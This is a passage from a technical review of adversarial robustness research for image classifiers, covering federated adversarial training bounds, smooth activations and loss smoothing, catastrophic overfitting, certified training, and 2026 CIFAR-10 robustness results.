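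RSA had the smallest generalization gap of the three methods. In another SVHN experiment, with 40 clients and a radius of 2, using more noise samples reduced the gap. The researchers recommend at most five samples to limit computation. With ten-step PGD, five samples take 55 gradient computations per training example instead of 11. The researchers also ran the three main experiments on CIFAR-10.

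Since SSA is ordinary adversarial training, comparing it with RSA on the same network tests the effect of adding parameter noise. RSA's narrower gap agrees with Xing and colleagues' experiments with weight noise, where much of the narrowing came from lower training accuracy. Ding and colleagues plot only the gap, so it is unclear whether RSA improved accuracy on attacked test images or only lowered it on training images.

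The comparison with OPSA is weaker still. SSA and RSA used a network with six convolutional and two linear layers, but OPSA used a compressed version with three convolutional and two linear layers. The supposedly over-parameterized method therefore had the shallower network, and neither network has the two-layer form that the theorem requires. Because OPSA and SSA train in the same way, any difference between their generalization gaps must come from the networks or from chance. The paper doesn't describe an experiment that varies the width s.

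The fixed learning rate also departs from the theorems for SSA and RSA, which require steps that shrink like 1/(t + 1). With γ = 0.01, 10 million parameters and L = c = K = 1, the RSA theorem would allow an initial step of at most 0.0000008. The experiments therefore show how noise behaves at practical step sizes, which the theorem does not cover.

Two of the experiments use a radius of 1, which is small compared with the usual 8. If those runs had lasted 1,000 rounds with one noise sample, this radius would be below the threshold of 1.4, and SSA would have the smaller bound, ignoring constants. RSA's smaller gap in practice therefore doesn't clearly confirm the formula.

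Adding clients in the experiment also makes their data more alike. With a = 1, a client takes 81% of its data from its own part when there are 20 clients, but only 61% when there are 40. The dataset is fixed, so each client gets a smaller share as clients are added, and mn stays roughly the same. Under the paper's bounds, the benefit of adding clients would therefore have to come from a smaller D.

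### Giving some clients more weight

Ding and colleagues also study a variant called Slack FAL, which changes how the server averages the clients' parameters. The server gives a relative weight of 1 + w to the clients with the lowest adversarial loss and 1 − w to the rest, where w is between 0 and 1. This reduces the influence of clients whose data are unusual or hard to learn. If m̂ clients receive the larger weight, the theorem divides the terms for starting loss and client differences by

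r = 1 + (w/(1 − w)) · 2m̂/m

and leaves the approximation error unchanged. In the experiments, a fifth of the clients received the larger weight, so w = 0.5 would give r = 1.4. The researchers report smaller gaps than with plain averaging when w is suitable, and recommend the variant when clients' data differ a lot.

The proof of this improvement is flawed because it obtains the factor r by subtracting one upper bound from another, which doesn't produce a valid bound. The factor is correct if the differing example belongs to a client with the smaller weight. But with w = 0.5, a client with the larger weight has about 2.1 times as much influence as under plain averaging, so changing one of its examples can move the model further. The average influence across all clients is unchanged. Reweighting may still help in practice, but the theorem doesn't prove this.

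*slack federated adversarial training* (2025) extends the reweighting method to groups in which some clients train against attacks and others train normally. Its experiments use benchmark and real-world datasets, and its theory concerns convergence.

### Later work on federated training

No one appears to have independently replicated the ranking of SSA, RSA and OPSA. *Towards Understanding Generalization of Federated Adversarial Learning*, a later ICML paper, instead analyses federated SGD and the Moreau envelope. Its bounds for SGD get worse as attacks get stronger, while its bound for the envelope method doesn't depend on the perturbation. It also covers clients that must estimate gradients from loss values. A useful next experiment would be to train the same network with plain adversarial training, parameter noise and the envelope, using the same number of gradient computations for each,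 and to report both robust test accuracy and the generalization gap.

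## Do smoother losses make deep networks easier to train robustly?

Robust test accuracy can rise because training reaches a lower adversarial loss, or because more of the model's training performance carries over to new data. Telling these apart requires the loss or accuracy on attacked training images, which many experiments on deep networks don't report. The experiments below also differ in whether they smooth the attack size, the activation functions, the labels, or the parameters.

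### The loss surface at larger perturbation radii

After proving their bound on gradient jumps, Liu and colleagues trained an 18-layer residual network on CIFAR-10 with different values of ε and recorded the size of the gradient during the first and last 2,000 updates. With a large ε, the early gradients were small, the parameters barely moved and the error on attacked training images fell slowly. By the end of training, the gradients of an ordinarily trained network had almost vanished, but those of adversarially trained networks were large, and were larger for larger ε.

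Bouncing across kinks would produce large gradients at the end of training. The slow start probably has a different cause. A network with small random weights gives nearly the same output for every image, and a strong attack makes it hard to improve on a constant output. Liu and colleagues had proved this for linear classifiers. They also point to "dead" ReLU units, which output zero for every training image. These units are immune to attack, so adversarial training favours them, and if every unit in a layer is dead, the layers before it stop learning. Smoothing the kinks of the maximum wouldn't solve either problem.

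Liu and colleagues then measured the loss's steepest curvature by estimating the 20 largest eigenvalues of its matrix of second derivatives. These eigenvalues grew with ε, so training under stronger attacks ended in sharper minima. However, a sharp minimum can still be smooth, and they acknowledge that the link between sharp minima and poor generalization is disputed.

The researchers also moved the trained parameters a short distance each way along a chosen direction and compared the perturbations that PGD found at the two points. Along a random direction, the perturbations were nearly the same and the robust error didn't change. Along the direction of steepest curvature, the perturbations differed much more and the robust error rose sharply. This is fairly direct evidence that abrupt changes in the attack accompany a rough loss in a real network. It doesn't show which causes which, because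 a step that changes the model a lot would also change the attacks on it.

### Raising the perturbation radius gradually

If a large ε makes the loss rough, training could start with a small one. Liu and colleagues raised ε from zero to its target, linearly or along a cosine curve, and then held it there. In a periodic version, they reset ε and the learning rate after epochs 100 and 150 of a 200-epoch run, saved the network at the end of each period, and combined the three networks' predictions. The table gives error rates on CIFAR-10 at ε = 8/255. The robust errors are for AutoPGD, a version of PGD that adjusts its own step size.

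| Training | ResNet-18, unaltered images | ResNet-18, attacked | VGG, unaltered images | VGG, attacked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Constant ε, one network | 18.6% | 57.3% | 28.3% | 58.2% |
| Rising ε, one network | 18.6% | 55.7% | 23.6% | 57.7% |
| Constant ε, three networks | 21.0% | 50.3% | 28.3% | 55.5% |
| Rising ε, three networks | 20.3% | 49.7% | 21.9% | 54.3% |

Periodic scheduling cut the robust error of ResNet-18 by 7.6 points, but 7.0 of those points came from resetting the learning rate and combining three networks, with ε held constant. Raising ε cut the error by a further 0.6 points for the ensemble and by 1.6 points for a single network. For the VGG network, raising ε helped mainly on unaltered images.

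The single networks come from the end of a 200-epoch run, when robust overfitting is usually well under way, so part of the ensemble's advantage may come from including a network saved at epoch 100. Liu and colleagues report only test errors for these schedules, so the table can't separate easier optimisation from better generalization.

Their MNIST experiments give clearer evidence about optimisation. Gradually raising ε to 0.4 (on a 0–1 pixel scale) sped up training at low learning rates and prevented divergence at high ones. Gradually raising the learning rate instead didn't have a similar effect. But scheduling ε changes the loss only until ε reaches its target, so the final loss has the same kinks as it would without the schedule.

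### Smooth activation functions

ReLU units also add kinks to the network itself. In *Smooth Adversarial Training*, Xie, Tan and colleagues (2020) replaced them with smooth functions such as SILU, which multiplies its input x by 1/(1 + exp(−x)). They trained a 50-layer residual network on ImageNet against single-step PGD with ε = 4 on the 0–255 scale, and tested it against 200-step PGD. SILU raised robust accuracy from 33.0% to 42.3% and accuracy on unaltered images from 68.8% to 69.7%, without extra computation. Smooth activations do not remove the kinks that come from maximising the loss over the attacker's perturbations.

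Swapping the activation function changes its whole shape, so the researchers ran two checks on whether smoothness was responsible. The first used a smooth function that, like ReLU but unlike SILU, is zero for all negative inputs. It still reached 40.3% robust accuracy. The second used ELU, which equals x for positive inputs and a(exp(x) − 1) for negative ones, so its slope is continuous at zero only if a = 1. Raising a from 1 to 2 creates a kink at zero, and robust accuracy fell from 41.1% to 33.2%. A variant of ELU that stays smooth for every a lost only 0.5 points over the same range.

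Other properties of the activation function also matter. Robust accuracy among the smooth functions ranged from 38.7% to 42.3%. On CIFAR-10, with an 18-layer network and single-step training, the softplus function log(1 + exp(x)) improved robust accuracy by 2.3 points, but SILU and ELU made it significantly worse. Their training errors were also 4.1 and 10.6 points higher than ReLU's, so these smoother networks were harder to train.

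### Better attacks or better parameter updates?

Xie and colleagues also smoothed the gradients for the attack and for the parameter update separately. They kept ReLU in the network but, when computing gradients, replaced its slope, which jumps from 0 to 1, with

1/(1 + exp(−10x))

This equals the average slope of ReLU when logistic noise is added to its input, so the method resembles randomized smoothing inside each unit. The network's loss function stays the same.

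| Smoothed gradient used for | Accuracy on unaltered images | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Neither | 68.8% | 33.0% |
| Attack only | 68.3% | 34.5% |
| Parameter update only | 69.4% | 35.8% |
| Both | 68.9% | 36.9% |

Better parameter updates helped nearly twice as much as better attacks. Adding a second attack step improved the unmodified network by only 0.6 points, so extra computation can provide at least part of the benefit of better attacks.

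Xie and colleagues also reported training losses, so theirs is one of the few experiments with direct evidence about optimisation. Smoothing the parameter update lowered the training loss from 2.71 to 2.59 and raised robust accuracy by 2.8 points. Training the unmodified network for twice as long lowered the loss almost as far, to 2.62, but reduced robust accuracy by 1.8 points. The two networks therefore differed by 4.6 points in robustness despite nearly equal training losses. Smoother updates did make optimisation easier, but a lower training loss can't explain the whole gain. The rest could reflect better generalization to new images or better resistance to attacks stronger than the single-step one used in training.

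### Catastrophic overfitting

Training against a single-step attack takes little compute but can lead to catastrophic overfitting, in which a network becomes almost perfectly robust to that attack within a few updates while losing all its robustness to multi-step attacks. Unlike robust overfitting, this is mainly an optimisation failure. The single-step attack no longer finds inputs that come close to maximising the loss, so training lowers the loss on those weaker inputs instead of the worst-case loss.

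Single-step adversarial training is more likely to fail at larger perturbation radii. *Time-Efficient Evaluation and Enhancement of Adversarial Robustness in Deep Neural Networks* (2025) gives an example on CIFAR-100 with ℓ∞ attacks. At ε = 8/255, N-FGSM, a single-step method that first adds random noise to the image, reached 22.7% accuracy under AutoAttack, close to the 23.8% of multi-step training. At ε = 32/255, N-FGSM fell to zero, while multi-step training kept 4.1%.

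Sparse attacks, which may change a few pixels by any amount, are a harder case. Zhong, Huang and Liu (2025), in *Fast Adversarial Training against Sparse Attacks Requires Loss Smoothing*, trained 18-layer residual networks on CIFAR-10 and tested them against attacks on up to 20 pixels. Robust accuracy was 36.2% after training with a 20-step attack and 0.0% after training with a one-step attack. The one-step network was more accurate on images altered by a one-step attack (90.4%) than on unaltered images (77.5%). Zhong and colleagues trace the failure to the attack's choice of pixels, so existing remedies that adjust the size of the perturbation were ineffective or insufficient.

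They also argue that a rough loss makes the problem worse. Two sparse perturbations can be much further apart than two ℓ∞ perturbations of the usual size, which allows larger jumps in the gradient. The measured curvature was higher for sparse attacks than for ℓ1, ℓ2 and ℓ∞ attacks, even when the sparse attacker could change just one pixel. Of the networks compared, only those trained on sparse attacks suffered catastrophic overfitting. But the ℓ1 and ℓ∞ networks were trained with methods designed to prevent it, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of a rough loss.

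### Soft labels and a trade-off loss

Zhong and colleagues combine two ways of smoothing the objective. A trade-off loss mixes the ordinary loss with the adversarial one:

(1 − λ)g + λh, with λ between 0 and 1

If g is smooth, all the kinks come from h, so the jumps in the gradient shrink by a factor of λ. Soft labels replace a single answer, such as "cat", with a probability for each class, here taken from a moving average of the network's earlier predictions. The researchers prove that soft labels can make the loss less steep, but their bound on the jumps in the gradient stays the same.

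The experiments suggest that the trade-off loss is the worse remedy for kinks, although this theory predicts it should be the better one. The table shows robust accuracy after one-step training. "Noise" means adding random noise to the images, as N-FGSM does. TRADES already combines a trade-off with a kind of soft label, the network's output on the original image.

| Training loss | Nothing added | Soft labels | Soft labels and noise |
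|---|---|---|---|
| Adversarial | 0.0% | 29.3% | 43.8% |
| Trade-off | 2.6% | 30.3% | 39.2% |
| TRADES, standard attack | 31.0% | 61.4% | 63.0% |
| TRADES, attack on the TRADES loss | 55.4% | 59.4% | 62.6% |

The trade-off loss alone still led to catastrophic overfitting, while soft labels alone prevented it. Adding the trade-off loss to soft labels and noise lowered accuracy. So the trade-off loss, which shrinks the kinks, contributed little by itself, and soft labels have no proven effect on the kinks. The soft-label method also gives different weights to different training images, which could explain some of its effect.

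The attack's objective also mattered. The last two rows use the same loss for the parameter update and differ only in the objective that the attack maximises. Without additions, changing that objective raised robust accuracy by 24.4 points.

The best one-step combination trained in 50 minutes and came within 2.5 points of the 65.5% reached by the same additions with a 20-step attack, which took 5 hours and 22 minutes. Soft labels also raised ordinary 20-step training from 36.2% to 55.5%, so they help even with a much stronger attack. This may be because they discourage the network from memorising its training labels, but Zhong and colleagues don't separate this effect from easier optimisation.

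These figures may be somewhat too high. They rely on Sparse-AutoAttack, a combination of sparse attacks, and *Propose with the Gradient, Accept with the Loss* (2026) introduces an attack that was significantly stronger on seven of 13 CIFAR-10 test configurations.

Catastrophic overfitting also remains a problem for ℓ∞ training. *Catastrophic Overfitting is Weight Drift the Training Loss Cannot See* (2026) describes a strong single-step method that collapsed in half its runs on CIFAR-10. With a safeguard, none of four runs collapsed, and average accuracy under AutoAttack was 50.5%. Under a separate strong attack, accuracy was within 0.1 points of that from multi-step training with weight averaging.

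### Why tighter certified bounds can train worse networks

Training against PGD can underestimate the adversarial loss. Certified training instead minimises an upper bound on that loss. This bound can be used to prove that no attack within ε will succeed. The simplest method, interval bound propagation (IBP), computes a lower and upper bound on each neuron's value, layer by layer. DeepPoly gives tighter bounds by tracking linear functions of the input. Networks trained with IBP have often had higher certified accuracy than networks trained with tighter bounds, even though a tighter bound should make a better training loss.

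*Gaussian Loss Smoothing Enables Certified Training with Tight Convex Relaxations* (Balauca, Müller and colleagues, 2024) builds on earlier explanations of this paradox. When the input to a ReLU unit can be positive or negative, DeepPoly bounds the unit from below with a line. The line's slope is 0 if the input range extends further below zero and 1 if it extends further above, so a tiny change in the parameters can switch the slope.

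One example is a single unit with output max(x + w, 0) + 1, where x lies between −1 and 1. For w just below zero, DeepPoly's lower bound on the output is 1. For w just above zero, the bound is w, so it drops suddenly from 1 to 0 as w crosses zero. This is worse than a kink, where only the slope jumps. The exact adversarial loss of a continuous model never jumps like this. IBP's bounds are looser but change continuously.

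### Averaging the certified loss over parameter noise

Gaussian Loss Smoothing averages the certified loss over Gaussian noise of standard deviation σ added to each parameter. The averaged loss is smooth even where the certified loss jumps. Balauca and colleagues estimate its gradient in two ways. PGPE compares loss values at pairs of points on opposite sides of the parameters θ, much like the gradient-free method of Lin and colleagues. RGS averages gradients at random nearby points, as Duchi and colleagues do.

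The table shows certified accuracy on MNIST with ε = 0.1 for a network of about 5,200 parameters. CROWN-IBP is a hybrid with intermediate tightness.

| Bound, from loosest to tightest | No smoothing | PGPE | RGS |
|---|---|---|---|
| IBP | 91.2% | 87.0% | 90.5% |
| CROWN-IBP | 88.8% | 90.2% | 90.7% |
| DeepPoly | 90.0% | 91.5% | 91.9% |

With smoothing, the tightest bound gave the best result. The PGPE runs, unlike the others, started from a network already trained against PGD, so comparing RGS with no smoothing is fairer than comparing either with PGPE.

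The researchers acknowledge that RGS has a theoretical flaw, because averaging gradients doesn't account for jumps. In the one-unit example, the bound has slope 0 to the left of w = 0 and slope 1 to the right, so the average gradient at w = 0 is 0.5. With σ = 0.1, the smoothed bound has a slope of about −3.5 there, because the noise also averages over the drop. RGS would therefore move w in the wrong direction. Its better results can't come from smoothing out the jumps, although it does smooth kinks elsewhere. The parameter noise may also act as a regulariser.

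Larger networks weaken the paradox. On CIFAR-10 with ε = 2/255 and a network of 281,000 parameters, DeepPoly, the tighter bound, reached a certified accuracy of 53.2% without smoothing, compared with 45.4% for IBP. RGS raised DeepPoly's accuracy to 54.9%. At ε = 8/255, DeepPoly with RGS reached 25.3%, compared with 29.1% for IBP. Starting from the IBP network's weights raised the DeepPoly result to 29.3%.

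The amount of noise also matters. Plots of the loss around one trained network still showed a bad local minimum at σ = 0.000001. It disappeared at σ = 0.00005, and at σ = 0.0005 the loss was almost flat. But in training with PGPE, values between 0.001 and 0.01 worked about equally well, so a plot of the loss surface is a poor guide to the best setting.

Computation is the main obstacle. Increasing the number of PGPE samples from 64 to 1,024 raised certified accuracy on MNIST from 94.1% to 94.5%, but increased training time from 88 to 1,192 GPU-hours. RGS uses two samples and is up to 40 times faster. Based on the reported time per epoch, it still needs about 350 GPU-hours for the 281,000-parameter CIFAR-10 network, while the strongest rival method, based on IBP, took just over three hours. Most of that difference comes from DeepPoly, since RGS only doubles DeepPoly's computation. The study's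 largest network, with 17.2 million parameters, required too much computation to train this way. Trained with the IBP-based method, it had the highest certified accuracy on CIFAR-10, at 63.2%.

Balauca and colleagues attribute the benefit to optimisation. But when they compare bounds, they report accuracy on held-out images and not the final training loss, so better generalization could account for some of the benefit.

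### Robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 in 2026

Bunzel (2026) reports in *VanillaBench* that the most robust CIFAR-10 model on RobustBench, a public leaderboard, correctly classifies 75.28% of test images under AutoAttack with ε = 8/255. The same model gets 93.6% of unaltered images right, compared with 99.5% for the best ordinary model.

The last step to this record made the network less smooth. In *MeanSparse*, Amini, Teymoorianfard and colleagues (2024) took a trained network with a robust accuracy of 73.71% and added a threshold before each activation function. The threshold replaces any value close to its average with the average itself, which removes small variations that an attacker could exploit. Its output jumps at the edges of this range, and its gradient is zero inside the range, where most values lie. The zero gradient would block learning, so the researchers added the threshold only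 after training. Operations like this can also hide useful gradients from an attacker, but AutoAttack includes a black-box attack that doesn't rely on gradients.

The underlying network, from *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies* (Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues, 2024), does use several kinds of smoothing: SILU activations, TRADES, weight averaging and label smoothing, a simple form of soft labels that moves a tenth of the probability away from the labelled class. SILU had hurt robustness on CIFAR-10 in Xie and colleagues' single-step runs, so its effect depends on the rest of the training method. The network's training doesn't include averaging over parameter noise, a Moreau envelope or a soft maximum over perturbations.

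Bartoldson and colleagues attribute their progress mainly to scale and efficient use of computation. Their best network trained on 300 million synthetic images. They predict that robust accuracy will level off near 90%, however much computation training uses. Humans also score about 90% on the attacked images, because some attacks change a picture so much that its original label no longer fits. Bartoldson and colleagues predict that reaching human performance with current methods would take about 10³⁰ operations, roughly a billion times what their best network used.

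Wu, Song and colleagues, in *Vision Transformers Beat WideResNets on Small Scale Datasets Adversarial Robustness*, came close to the record in 2025 with 74.97%, using a different type of network. Their experiments allow a rough comparison of label smoothing with synthetic data. Label smoothing of 0.1 raised AutoAttack accuracy from 70.5% to 71.1%, and larger amounts didn't improve it further. Replacing 90% of the real training images with synthetic ones raised accuracy under 40-step PGD from 56.9% to 73.8%.

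With abundant synthetic data, there may also be less robust overfitting for smoothing to reduce. Robust overfitting develops when a network trains on the same images many times, and in nearly all of Bartoldson and colleagues' scaling experiments each synthetic image appeared only once. *Expanding the Role of Diffusion Models for Robust Classifier Training* (2026) notes that methods aimed at robust overfitting reportedly reduce accuracy on unaltered images when training uses synthetic data. Its own method improves accuracy on both unaltered and adversarial images by teaching the classifier to use features from the image-generating model.
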